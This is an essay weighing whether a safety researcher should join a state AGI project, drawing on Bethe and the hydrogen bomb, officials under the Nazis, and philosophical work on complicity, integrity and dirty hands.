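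Molecular biologists collectively paused some of their research in the 1970s. Paul Berg was preparing to put the genome of a virus with tentative links to cancer into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* recounts how Robert Pollack helped persuade him to stop, in case the new strain escaped and infected people. Berg then became a leading advocate of a temporary moratorium on such research, and in 1975 about 140 experts met at Asilomar in California to agree on guidelines. The biologists had advantages that AI researchers might lack. They belonged to a small field, their pause was temporary, and no government thought its survival depended on their finishing first.

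After Hiroshima, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, acting alone, refused to send a copy of an earlier paper to a researcher at an aircraft company. He admitted that the man could find the paper elsewhere and that his own protest could only be "pro forma". But he published his letter in the *Atlantic Monthly* because the refusal gave him a chance to raise the moral question. Wiener expected his refusal to leave the work almost unaffected, but hoped it would help the opposition.

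A single determined defector can also break a collective refusal. During the secret debate over the hydrogen bomb, the physicist Edward Teller went to Washington to see a senator. In Teller's account, *Reasons for working on the hydrogen bomb while others wouldn't*, John Manley, the secretary of the government's General Advisory Committee on atomic energy, met him at the station and asked him not to see the senator. Manley told him that everyone who knew about the bomb agreed they must not work on it, and begged him not to break the unanimity. Teller offered to cancel, but said he would tell the senator's office why. Manley told him he had better keep the appointment.

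This is only Teller's recollection, and Manley exaggerated the agreement, since several other prominent scientists also wanted the bomb. But the story illustrates why a refusal organised in private is fragile. The scientists who signed the SDI pledge, by contrast, told Congress and each other what they were doing.

### When both sides say it

Scientists on both sides of an arms race can argue that the other side will build the weapon anyway, as American and Soviet physicists could about the hydrogen bomb. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it" (quoted in Galison and Bernstein, *In Any Light*, 1989).

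The argument may be wrong to treat the rival's conduct as fixed. In *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (April 1950), Hans Bethe objected that Americans wrongly thought of Soviet decisions as independent of their own. The United States had just announced that it would try to build the bomb. The Soviets learned from this that American experts thought it feasible, and Bethe thought the announcement might have led them to make the same decision.

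Suppose the United States and China each have an AGI project, and a careful researcher in each country is deciding whether to join. By joining, each would cut the risk from their own project by 1 point. But each would also make their own project faster and more credible, which would lead the other country to hurry, adding 1.5 points to the risk from that country's project. If both researchers assume that joining won't change what the other country does, both see a benefit of 1 point and join. The total risk then rises by 1 point, even though each researcher was right about the effect on their own project.

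These numbers are illustrative too. A rival may also be racing already. Herbert York, a physicist and historian of the bomb, later noted that the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme had begun by 1949, before the American announcement. If Bethe thought the announcement might have started that programme, he was wrong, though it could still have made the Soviets work faster. Researchers deciding whether to join an AGI project would need to know how the other side would respond, and might have to rely on what their own government told them.

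### Hans Bethe and the hydrogen bomb

Bethe, a physicist, had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War. In October 1949 Teller asked him to come back full-time to work on the hydrogen bomb. Teller had already asked Fermi. In an interview recorded by Web of Stories, Teller recalls Fermi saying that he hoped the bomb would not work and that he would not take part in the work himself. Teller says he then "went to the next man", who was Bethe.

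Bethe also declined to work on the weapon. In February 1950, two weeks after President Truman announced the programme, he told the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, that developing it was morally wrong and bad for national security. He said he would take no part in discussions of it but might reconsider if war broke out. He also joined eleven other physicists in asking the United States to promise never to use the bomb first.

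In his article that April, Bethe argued that America's quarrel with the Soviet Union was mainly about methods, so the country would betray its own cause by adopting mass slaughter. He also thought the hydrogen bomb would weaken the United States militarily, because the Soviets would get one too and America had more large cities to lose, many of them within reach of submarines. He believed ordinary atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The only reason he accepted for building the hydrogen bomb was to deter the Soviets from using theirs.

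The Korean War began in June 1950, and Bethe started consulting on the bomb that summer. In 1954 he testified at the hearing that led to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, losing his security clearance. Bethe said in his *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that he had mainly hoped to prove the weapon impossible, which would have made the country safer than any bomb could. Galison and Bernstein put more weight on Korea and the general fear of the Soviet Union. The two explanations are compatible, since the war could explain the timing of his decision and the hope could explain what he thought he would achieve.

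In a 1968 interview quoted by the Arms Control Association, Bethe gave a third reason: "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would." He also said he had thought he might still be a force for disarmament if he was around Los Alamos. This is almost the modern form of the reply to the legitimation argument. However, he said it 18 years later, and it was not the main motive he had given under oath.

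Bethe's hope of proving the bomb impossible lasted less than a year. During 1950 Fermi, who had also begun to help despite having refused, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam showed that Teller's design was unlikely to work. In the spring of 1951 Teller and Ulam found a new design, which used radiation from an atomic explosion to compress the hydrogen fuel. Bethe now believed that the United States should have the bomb first and as soon as possible. He spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953, leading the theoretical work. The first full test succeeded in November 1952.

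In a memoir that Bridger quotes, Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, recalled that his misgivings faded as the daily work absorbed him. Bethe, by contrast, said that a new fact had changed his mind. But he had joined with a plan for only one outcome, and when the bomb turned out to be possible, he was already advising the people who would build it.

#### What his presence changed

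Whether Bethe worked on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 probably made no difference to the schedule. He testified that more people could not have sped up the work that year, because nobody had a design that worked. The laboratory also found staff without the people who refused. Bethe reports in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (written in 1954, published in this version in 1989) that its theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950. Ulam and Fermi did the most important calculations of the kind he had hoped to do himself.

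Bethe's contribution after the spring of 1951 is harder to judge. The theorists hit serious difficulties early in 1952, while he was at Los Alamos, and solved them by June. Without him, they might have needed longer. But Teller, whom Bethe credited with more ideas than anyone else on the project, left Los Alamos in the autumn of 1951 after quarrelling over who should run the work, and the test still took place on schedule. If the project could manage without Teller by then, it could perhaps have managed without Bethe too, though Bethe was part of the reason Teller was no longer needed. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought that somebody would have invented the hydrogen bomb by 1960 even if Teller had never been born.

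Officials thought Bethe's name was valuable. In March 1950, Bradbury complained that he was struggling to recruit theorists, partly because Oppenheimer, Bethe and Weisskopf lacked enthusiasm and influenced others. That month, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission planned to show Bethe parts of the confession of Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. Strauss believed this would "straighten Bethe out" and have "a salutary effect" on other physicists, according to an FBI memo.

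It is less clear that other physicists followed Bethe when he changed his mind. In March 1951, months after Bethe had begun consulting, the Princeton physicist John Wheeler begged his former student Richard Feynman to join. He appealed to how hard Feynman would be to replace, telling him he would make a bigger difference on this work than anywhere else in the national effort. Feynman declined. In April, Wheeler was still dismayed by how few theorists had joined, and had decided to set up a group at Princeton because they would not move to Los Alamos. The new bomb design seems to have won over more of the doubters than Bethe's example did, because it convinced them that the Soviets could build the bomb too.

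When Bethe fell silent, the opposition lost one of its clearest public voices. A poll in March 1950 found that 68% of Americans wanted to seek international control before going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, but most of them expected the attempt to fail. By the end of the year, the Korean War had ended most open opposition among scientists. An agreement would also have needed Moscow's consent, and as Garwin and Gottfried (2005) note in *Hans in War and Peace*, Andrei Sakharov's memoirs later revealed that the Soviet authorities would never have considered one. Bethe's silence therefore probably did the opposition little harm, though he couldn't have known that in 1950.

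Bethe did become an influential advocate of arms control. He joined President Eisenhower's scientific advisory committee in 1957, pressed for a study of whether a ban on nuclear tests was feasible, and chaired the group that carried it out. He then advised the American delegation at the Geneva talks of 1958. The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and at sea, but not underground. Garwin and Gottfried, who both worked with Bethe, thought it did little to slow the arms race. His work on the hydrogen bomb may have helped him get a hearing, since nobody could accuse him of not understanding the weapon or of refusing to serve. But he already had a great reputation from the Manhattan Project, so he might have had much the same influence without working on the hydrogen bomb.

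#### His later judgement

By 1954 Bethe considered the hydrogen bomb a calamity. He thought the United States should have paused to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding to build it. He argued that the country's position would have been tolerable even if only the Soviets had built the bomb. If he was right, his help was much less urgently needed than it had seemed in 1951. According to the encyclopedia article *Bethe, Hans*, he believed that scientists should always feel responsible for the consequences of their work, but he did not argue for simple answers. In the 1968 interview, after explaining that joining had seemed quite logical, he said that "sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist".

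Bethe also changed his mind about collective refusal. For much of his life he held that scientists were responsible for their own actions but had no right to refuse as a group to work on weapons of mass destruction, according to a review of his biography in American Scientist (2000). In 1995, on the 50th anniversary of Hiroshima, he called on all scientists in all countries to stop developing and making nuclear weapons, and said that individuals could still influence events by "withholding their skills". The reviewer thought this was perhaps inconsistent with his earlier view. The 1995 call avoided one difficulty he had faced in 1950, because it was also addressed to Russian and Chinese scientists.

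## Complicity and integrity when someone else would do the work

When Bethe said that somebody else would have worked on the hydrogen bomb, he meant that his refusal would have changed little. Even if he was right, it might still have been wrong for him to help. Philosophers often discuss this possibility through George, a fictional chemist Bernard Williams invented for his half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973).

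George has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain on the family is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. The job will certainly go to a rival who has no scruples and will probably push the research harder.

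A utilitarian, who judges acts by the good and harm they produce, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. As Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) points out, Williams objected to how utilitarians reach their answer in such cases, not necessarily to the answer itself. His complaint, which philosophers call the integrity objection, is that they leave out the idea that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do. George is committed to opposing these weapons, yet on the utilitarian view his duty to work on them grows stronger the keener his rival is.

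The objection applies less neatly to a safety researcher. George could do good only by doing his job less zealously than his rival would, whereas a safety researcher would do good by doing well at work they already care about. By joining, the researcher could therefore be acting on their deepest commitment instead of violating it.

George also has no reputation to lend. Utilitarians sometimes argue that an act that looks best in itself could set a bad precedent. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his argument, Williams replies that George's situation isn't public enough to set a precedent. A famous safety researcher's situation is public enough, so George's case can help someone decide whether to contribute their labour to a dangerous project, but not whether to contribute their name.

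### Is refusal self-indulgent?

Consequentialists usually reply that George is being squeamish. If his rival develops a deadlier gas, George's refusal will not have helped the victims. Glover described this kind of refusal as a possessive attitude towards one's own virtue.

Williams answered the charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He agreed that people can be morally self-indulgent, but he thought the fault lay in a particular motive. A self-indulgent person cares less about the people who need help than about being the sort of person who helps them. George would be guilty of this if he refused because he liked to think of himself as a man of principle, but not if he refused because of what the weapons do to people. Someone who says "not through me" might be moved by fear, pride or horror at the act itself, so we can't infer a suspect motive from the words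 alone.

On this account, people can also accept a job out of self-indulgence. Williams imagined a man who abandons someone who depends on him, in the name of the general welfare, because he is attached to his image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian. A safety researcher might similarly join a state AGI project because they enjoy being the responsible one. Williams gave some weight to whether people suffer for their choice, though he thought it hard to identify anyone's motives, including one's own.

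This is a good defence of the refuser's character, but it doesn't show that refusing was right. If the replacement would miss a dangerous fault that the researcher would have caught, the researcher needs a reason for refusing that outweighs the fault. Williams assumed for the sake of argument that in choices like George's, refusing is practically certain to lead to the worse outcome. He also accepted that the more horrible the act, the more probable its good result must be. Researchers considering a state AGI project would rarely have anything like that certainty. They may not know who would replace them, or whether the managers would listen to either of them.

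### Arendt on obedience

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany in 1933, criticised officials who stayed in their jobs and later explained that somebody worse would have replaced them. *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (Luban, 2021) sets out her argument and tests it against the careers of two German lawyers. Arendt held that obedience in politics is support, whatever the official privately thinks. She argued that the regime would have collapsed if all the supposed opponents of the Nazis had stayed at home. She also thought that staying damages people's judgement, writing that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil".

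Luban suggests how obedience might work as support even when nobody intends it to. People who aren't sure how alarmed to be look at how others behave. When they see respectable colleagues at their desks as usual, they conclude that nothing too outrageous is going on, and their own presence reassures the next person. The legitimation argument relies on legislators and the public being reassured in a similar way.

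Arendt's argument is strongest as a case for refusing together, because a single official who goes home won't bring down a government. Luban objects that very few will go home. The argument also works best where opponents have to keep quiet. Carlsmith published an essay about his disagreements with his employer, which an official under the Nazis could not have done. A researcher who publicly calls a project dangerous but joins anyway gives it more limited support. But once secrecy rules prevent such public statements, outsiders will see only that the researcher still works there.

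### What makes someone more or less complicit

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong whose main author is someone else. Arendt's rule leaves little room for degrees of it. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, whose 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise* Luban uses, argue that a contributor's blame depends on four factors:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- how responsible the contributor is for having contributed, which depends on how freely and knowingly they acted;
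- how much they contributed;
- how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

Applied to a safety researcher, these factors can give different answers for the researcher's work and for their name.

A researcher who joins a state AGI project can be complicit only if the project does something wrong. The main wrong might be exposing people to a serious danger they never agreed to, for instance by continuing to train a system that had failed its safety tests. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about complicity too, even if they agree about everything the researcher did. The wrong is equally bad whether the researcher contributes labour or reputation to the project.

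Most well-known safety researchers could find other work, so they would be joining freely. They may know little about a classified project before they sign, which reduces their responsibility at first, but they become more responsible if they stay as they learn what it is doing. The same applies to the credibility their names lend the project. Bardeen could hardly be blamed for the credibility he lent to missile defence before he knew about the plan. A researcher who has read about that episode would find it harder to claim surprise if officials began citing their name to Congress.

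Labour and reputation differ most in how much they contribute. A researcher who finds dangerous faults and gets the managers to fix them is working against the wrong, while one who makes the system more useful may be contributing to it. Either contribution still counts even if a rival would have made it. Luban thinks that the excuse "someone else would have done it" may or may not remove blame, but that it would be "insane to deny causation". The philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further and holds people accountable for intentionally taking part in a collective wrong, regardless of how much difference they made.

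Since a famous researcher's reputation is harder to replace than their labour, it may be the more essential contribution. Lepora and Goodin also consider whether a contribution is reversible. A researcher can stop working for the project, but they can't undo a vote that their name has already helped to win.

The researcher's purpose is probably the factor most in their favour. Someone who joins to prevent an accident doesn't want people exposed to danger, and is less complicit than a colleague who wants to win the race whatever the risk. Many people would fall between the two, worrying about accidents but also wanting the United States to get AGI before China. But a good purpose doesn't limit the effect of the researcher's name on a senator who doesn't know why they joined. A famous researcher could therefore be somewhat complicit through their reputation even if their work is blameless,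 while an obscure one could be complicit only through work that speeds the project up.

### Two lawyers in the Third Reich

#### Bernhard Lösener

Lösener joined the Nazi Party in 1930 and became the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. In September 1935 his superiors flew him to Nuremberg to help draft the laws that stripped German Jews of citizenship. Party radicals wanted the laws to cover anyone with one Jewish great-grandparent. Lösener argued for a much narrower definition, and the final rule generally required at least three Jewish grandparents.

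He spent years defending that definition and claimed to have spared as many as 100,000 people of partly Jewish descent from persecution under the laws, and to have saved 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages by talking Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, out of deporting them. But he also helped write the decrees that enforced the laws and co-wrote an official commentary on them. He drafted a letter recommending the sterilisation of people with two Jewish grandparents. He later said that he did this to save them from being murdered, and that he had first made sure the sterilisation was technically impossible.

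Lösener asked for a transfer after learning in December 1941 that German Jews deported to Riga had been massacred. He kept handling urgent business in his old job until the transfer came through 15 months later. In 1944 he sheltered a couple on the run after the July plot to kill Hitler, and the Gestapo arrested him.

Luban doubts Lösener's numbers, which come mostly from Lösener's own self-serving memoir. A favourable legal category did not guarantee anyone's safety, and only about 20,000 Jews survived in Germany, many of them in hiding. Himmler may have had his own reasons for sparing people in mixed marriages. Lösener was sure that a zealot would have replaced him, but his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, was partly on his side and might have chosen someone like him. Lösener was also responsible for about ten years of work in the post, and his memoir covers little of it apart from his fights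 over definitions. Luban still accepts that Lösener may have saved a great many lives.

#### Helmuth James von Moltke

Moltke came from a famous military family and never joined the Nazi Party. From 1939 he advised the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, on international law and tried to make the armed forces obey it. That November, after losing an argument about economic warfare by 25 to one, he won his chief's backing and had the decision reversed. In 1941 he helped stop a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for every German soldier killed.

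He often failed, or won only a delay. In November 1941 he held up an anti-Jewish decree from Lösener's own ministry, but the government issued it later that month. He could not stop Hitler's order to shoot captured commandos. When he postponed the conscription of Dutch, Belgian and French civilians for forced labour, he calculated that he had given hundreds of thousands of people ten more days of normal life.

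Outside work, Moltke led the Kreisau Circle, a secret group that planned for a Germany without Hitler. The Gestapo arrested him in January 1944, and the regime executed him a year later.

Luban finds that Moltke did not contribute directly to the regime's crimes and shared none of its purposes. Lösener shared some of those purposes, since he wanted Jews to have a tolerable life as second-class subjects. He both worsened and reduced the persecution, and Luban doesn't think the two cancel out.

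Moltke's work is easier to defend than the legitimacy his name may have lent the regime. The day after the July plot failed, the conservative diarist Friedrich Reck-Malleczewen wrote that the plotters and men like Moltke had for years been "the cover" for the regime's crimes. Luban considers this very unfair to Moltke, whose legal work Reck almost certainly knew nothing about. But Reck hated the Nazis and followed the news closely. Luban reasons that if even he could mistake Moltke for a supporter, the apparent support of established names might have reassured less informed Germans, though one diary entry can't show how many.

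### When staying can be justified

Luban began his study inclined to agree with Arendt but concluded that she was wrong. Lösener and Moltke both did some good that they couldn't have done from outside, and neither seems to have lost the principles he started with. Luban saw no sign that either man's resignation would have inspired others. He also judged that the concrete good they did far outweighed any reassurance their presence gave.

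Luban thinks such a choice can succeed only if the official keeps trying to do some good or prevent some specific evil, because someone who merely disapproves in private has no excuse for staying. The official must also avoid Thomson's effectiveness trap of always saving their influence for a later fight. Luban suspects that continuing to object helps people keep their judgement, partly because backing down later would be embarrassing.

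The official also needs room to resist without losing their job or their life, which Luban calls *Spielraum*. Moltke had an unusual amount of it. The Abwehr kept its own personnel files, which partly shielded its staff from the Gestapo, and his chief, Admiral Canaris, opposed the regime. Moltke also made room for himself by objecting when nobody else would, and found that a surprising number of people would take a stand once somebody had gone first. If an official has no allies or silent sympathisers, Luban thinks Arendt is right and the official should leave.

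A safety researcher could use these conditions after joining as well as before. If managers overruled the researcher's first three objections and no colleague supported a fourth, the researcher would have good evidence that they lacked room to resist, however much authority they seemed to have when they accepted the job.

Two careers are enough to refute the claim that staying can never do good, but they can't show how often it does, and Luban acknowledges that neither man was representative. His comparison of concrete good with reassurance is also uncertain, because historians can sometimes count the people an official rescued but not the people whose doubts he quieted.

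### Replies to Luban

In *Response*, one of several replies to Luban's article printed in the same journal, Bilsky and Davidson (2021) object that Luban pays too much attention to individuals and too little to how regimes use law. Legal institutions can make a government look rational and restrained to its own citizens and to foreign investors. Lösener's narrower definition may have made persecution more acceptable to the German public, since a broader law would have threatened many more families and might have provoked wider opposition. A department of reputable lawyers checking the armed forces' conduct may also have encouraged Germans to believe there were no systematic atrocities.

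Bilsky and Davidson pose these as questions and offer no evidence of what Germans concluded. If they are right, though, an official's success can help legitimise a regime. A safety team that ended an AGI project's most alarming practice would make the project safer, but might also remove Congress's most likely reason to stop it. Whether this did more good than harm would depend on how dangerous the remaining practices were.

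They also describe Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who investigated corruption in the concentration camps. Morgen took pride in upholding the law, and came to regard the execution of 8,000 Soviet prisoners of war at Buchenwald as legal. When he discovered the gas chambers, he considered telling the foreign press but decided he could do more by prosecuting the officers who ran them for crimes they had not been ordered to commit, a plan that failed. A safety researcher could make a much milder version of this mistake by carefully checking whether each system had passed the approved tests while losing sight of whether anyone should be building it.

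Ernst Fraenkel resisted from outside the government, as a defence lawyer. He tried to keep his clients in the ordinary courts, where they had a better chance of surviving. He advised some to confess to things they hadn't done, because a prison sentence could keep them out of a concentration camp. He also secretly wrote a study of how the Nazi legal system worked and published it abroad in 1941. Fraenkel's career shows that people don't always have to choose between working for a regime and doing nothing. Benton's move to METR is another example, though a much safer one.

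Newland (*Response*, 2021) had faced the choice herself as a lawyer in the Justice Department office that reviews presidential orders. She stayed after Donald Trump's election in 2016 because she feared who would replace her, and she reasoned that the people affected by her work didn't care whether her hands were clean. For two years she tried to make orders less cruel and more lawful, and sometimes shouted at her superiors. She left in the autumn of 2018 and later decided that she and her colleagues should have resigned together early on.

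Newland adds two questions to Luban's framework. The first is how much more the official could have resisted. The department had given her an award for her work on executive orders, which she took as a sign that she could have resisted much more. The second is whether staying gave the government more room to act. She thought Trump's hold on his party was weak in 2017, and that competent lawyers gave his administration a false appearance of stability and respectability when it most needed one.

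The aftermath of the 2020 election changed her mind. Trump's campaign went to court without skilled government lawyers or leading private firms and lost repeatedly. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because good lawyers might have lost those cases too. Her point about timing is more persuasive, and it applies to a state AGI project that is still trying to win its first vote in Congress. But she didn't think everyone should have left. Department lawyers who investigated the administration or prosecuted ordinary fraud did not seem to her to be strengthening it. By that standard, a researcher who inspects the project for Congress would have less reason to refuse than one who makes its plans look respectable.

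Prince (2021), in *Response*, questions whether governments divide neatly into ethical and unethical ones, since even those with a good reputation commonly do evil. She would allow people to serve a government that does evil if the good they hope to achieve is urgent enough and they won't start to confuse reducing evil with committing a moderate amount of it. She also says they must not take part in the bad on the theory that the good they do cancels it out.

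The last condition is awkward for a researcher who decides by weighing the good done inside the project against the harm done outside it. They could still join if the good outweighed the harm, but on Prince's view that wouldn't excuse helping with something wrong. A researcher who runs honest safety tests could meet her condition more easily than one who also signs misleading public assurances to keep the job.

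### The limits of the comparison

Lösener and Moltke served a criminal regime that was murdering people. A state AGI project would impose a risk whose size experts dispute, and it might never hurt anyone. Luban insists that he is comparing the structure of officials' choices, not the morality of the governments they served. In a review for Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, a law professor argues that how evil and lawless a regime is should also affect how we judge the officials who serve it, and suggests that Arendt may have been so strict because Nazi Germany was so extreme.

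Luban reasons that if officials could do good even in the Third Reich, Arendt must be wrong about milder governments too. His argument supports the claim that staying can do good, but not that staying is easier to justify under a milder government. People have more room to resist inside a democratic government, but they also lose more by giving up their independence, because critics can do more from outside. Luban thought Lösener could have done nothing for Germany's Jews if he had left. An American safety researcher who turned down a state AGI project could testify to Congress, publish research or help another organisation test AI systems.

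If Congress had approved the project after an honest debate about the risks, a researcher who disagreed would have a weaker case for calling it wrong, and so for calling its staff complicit, because elected representatives have some right to decide which dangers a country should accept. But people in other countries would share the danger without having had a vote. The approval would also be a weaker justification if legislators had given it because they mistook the presence of well-known safety researchers for evidence that the project was safe. Researchers who knew about that mistake and didn't correct it could not use the vote to justify joining.

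## Dirty hands: whether joining can be right and still wrong someone

A researcher who joins a state AGI project may do wrong directly and also contribute to wrongs that other people commit. For example, they might let Congress believe they approve of a project they consider reckless. Suppose they do this to get a post where they can prevent a disaster, and they do prevent it. Joining was then the right decision, but the legislators they misled may still have a complaint against them.

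Philosophers call this a case of dirty hands, in which the right act, all things considered, still involves a real wrong. The political theorist Michael Walzer took the name from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a communist leader says his hands are dirty up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) answered that he didn't think anyone could.

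### Walzer's two politicians

One of Walzer's politicians is a decent candidate who needs a dishonest party boss's help to win an important election. In return, the boss wants school construction contracts for the next four years. The candidate hates the idea, and some people support him because they think he would never make such a deal. He may also wonder whether the cause or his own ambition is tempting him. Walzer thinks that if enough depends on the election, the candidate's supporters will hope he makes the deal anyway. If he does, he will not only feel bad but also believe he is guilty, and Walzer thinks that belief will be correct.

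The other politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. When he arrives in the colony to negotiate, officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader, who probably knows which apartment buildings contain bombs set to explode within 24 hours. He believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer says the politician has committed a moral crime, and that his willingness to admit it is the only evidence he can offer that he is still a good man.

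A famous safety researcher is more like the candidate than like the man who orders torture. People trust the candidate because of his reputation for integrity, and he uses that trust to do something they wouldn't expect of him.

Walzer drew on the German sociologist Max Weber, who in 1919 contrasted two approaches to political action. Under an ethic of ultimate ends, people do what is right and leave the results to God. Under an ethic of responsibility, they must answer for the foreseeable results of what they do. The second ethic can give a researcher reasons both for and against joining. They can't refuse merely to keep a clear conscience, but they must also answer for the foreseeable effect of their name on Congress.

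### Supreme emergencies

Walzer later adopted a much stricter standard. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he defended Britain's early bombing of German cities, which deliberately killed civilians, as a response to a "supreme emergency". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he considered the bombing gravely immoral but justified while a Nazi victory was likely, roughly until the end of 1941, and immoral without justification after that. In 2004 he wrote that dirty hands were not permissible when "anything less than the ongoingness of the community is at stake". Neither the corrupt deal nor the case of the hidden bombs would meet that standard.

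The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, quote an interview in which Walzer agreed that the threshold is lower in peacetime than in war. They attribute the difference to the vast numbers of innocent people that acts of war can kill. Joining a state AGI project is a peacetime act that kills nobody directly, so the lower threshold seems fairer.

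A researcher who thinks AGI could kill everyone might claim to meet the higher threshold too, because that danger is at least as great as any Walzer had in mind. But Walzer also required the danger to be imminent, which would be difficult to show years before the project could train a dangerous system. The emergency can also end while the researcher is still working on the project, as it did for Rotblat at Los Alamos.

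### Whether a right act can leave a wrong behind

Many philosophers think the idea of dirty hands is confused. They argue that if joining is best on balance, it is right, and an act can't be both right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai Nielsen held that people in these situations face two evils and should always choose the lesser. They will feel guilty afterwards, but on his view that doesn't make them guilty. The formula that compares a researcher's gain inside the project with the loss outside it fits this view, because it doesn't imply that the researcher owes anything to those who bear the loss.

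Defenders of dirty hands reply that a justified act can leave a moral remainder, meaning that the person still owes something to whoever they wronged. Suppose a researcher promises a group of critics to testify against the project's funding in March, but joins the project in February under rules that forbid testimony. Joining may have been right, but the critics still had a claim to that testimony, so the researcher owes them an explanation and perhaps help finding another witness. If the researcher had only given up a large salary, they would have lost something too, but nobody would have had a complaint.

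This reply makes the position seem much less contradictory. Joining is right because it was the best choice available, but it still wrongs people who had a claim on the researcher. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested that breaking a moral rule for good reasons may leave a "duty to make reparations", an idea that Walzer thought was closely connected to guilt.

A sceptic can also explain the guilt without admitting any wrong. R. M. Hare, one of the philosophers Walzer was answering, thought good people feel guilty about breaking moral rules even when they should break them, and that this guilt is useful because it stops them from breaking the rules too readily. Walzer objected that people who accepted this explanation would struggle to keep feeling guilty, since they would know they had done nothing wrong.

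Walzer compared two soldiers in a firing squad where some of the rifles hold blanks, so nobody knows who killed the prisoner. One soldier rightly believes the execution is just, and the blanks harmlessly spare him some distress. The other believes the prisoner is innocent but takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, Walzer thinks he can't have taken the prisoner's innocence seriously. A researcher is in a similar position to the second soldier if they think the project's staff list misleads Congress but feel better because theirs is only one of 40 names.

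None of this refutes Nielsen, who could say that people should honour claims like the critics' because doing so preserves trust. The two sides would often give a researcher the same advice. They would disagree if an apology could do no good, for example because the people the researcher misled will never find out. This could be the usual situation in a classified project. Nielsen's view seems to imply that the researcher then owes those people nothing, whereas on Walzer's view the researcher still owes them something.

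### Naming the wrong

Many harms do not wrong anyone. Michael Stocker, whom Nick and de Wijze quote, held that dirty hands involve more than "mere bads and harms" because they also involve betraying or violating people, principles or values. Anyone who applies the idea to joining a state AGI project therefore has to say what the wrong would be and who would suffer it.

A researcher who joins is most likely to wrong people by misleading the public about safety. The researcher deceives people if they know that officials are presenting their name as proof of safety, could correct them, and stay silent to keep the job. This wrongs the legislators who rely on that supposed proof when they vote, and the people whose safety depends on the vote. But the researcher hasn't deceived a senator who merely assumes the project is safe because they joined, since taking a job is not a statement about the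 employer.

A researcher may also help impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. Governments routinely impose small risks, for instance by licensing power stations, so imposing a risk is a serious wrong only if the danger is large and the people exposed to it had no fair say. The researcher's share of this wrong depends on the factors that determine complicity.

Former allies may feel betrayed without having been wronged. Critics of the project have no right to a colleague's career, and people can honestly change their minds. The critics do have a complaint if the researcher breaks a promise to them, such as a pledge to refuse, or helps officials portray them as extremists despite knowing their worries are reasonable.

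If the researcher can't name any such wrong, the decision is an ordinary hard choice. Consider an unknown engineer who has promised the critics nothing and would test the project's models honestly. The engineer might lose friends, money and the freedom to publish, and the opposition might lose a useful member. These losses count against joining. But nobody could reasonably demand an apology for them, so calling the decision a case of dirty hands would only make it sound more heroic.

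### Whether joining requires the wrong

A researcher who could have avoided the wrong has simply done wrong, and doesn't have dirty hands in Walzer's sense. They might have done as much good at an outside organisation such as METR, in which case they didn't need to join. Or they might have needed to join but not to deceive anyone, because the project would have hired them even if they had published their doubts.

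Philosophers have discussed a similar case in war. Victor Tadros argues that a person may take part in a war they know to be unjust to make their side fight with more restraint. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry doubts that one recruit could restrain an army enough to make up for the violations they would have to commit or condone, especially since armies are so authoritarian. It is more sympathetic to conscripts who do what they can to limit the harm.

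A researcher with the authority to halt a training run has a much better case than Tadros's recruit, but a junior analyst may not. If the government merged the AI companies into a single project, their existing safety staff would be more like conscripts, although they could still resign.

The table applies the test to four invented researchers.

| What the researcher does | Wrong | Could they avoid it? | Verdict |
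|---|---|---|---|
| Lets officials cite their name as proof of safety, to keep the only post that can stop a dangerous training run | Misleads Congress | No | Dirty hands |
| Does the same, though the managers would have accepted a public statement of doubts | Misleads Congress | Yes | Plain wrong |
| Breaks a pledge to the critics to fix a fault that nobody else understands | Betrays allies | No | Dirty hands |
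| Tests models honestly, promises nothing and misleads nobody | None | – | Ordinary hard choice |

The researchers in the top two rows behave identically. They can find out which row describes them only by asking the managers to accept a public statement, so a researcher who is afraid to ask can't claim that the deception was necessary.

### Acting without a mandate

Walzer designed his argument for politicians. Voters choose them to protect the public, so a leader who refuses to do something terrible may fail in the duties of the office. A safety researcher considering a job offer has no such office. Walzer thought that the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things. His argument might therefore permit a researcher to join, but it is a poor basis for saying they must.

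Even after joining, a researcher has only limited authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hiring a debt collector doesn't authorise torture, even if nothing else will recover the debt. Similarly, a Congress that pays someone to test AI systems hasn't authorised them to decide which false impressions would be good for Congress. Voters could at least remove an elected leader who made that decision.

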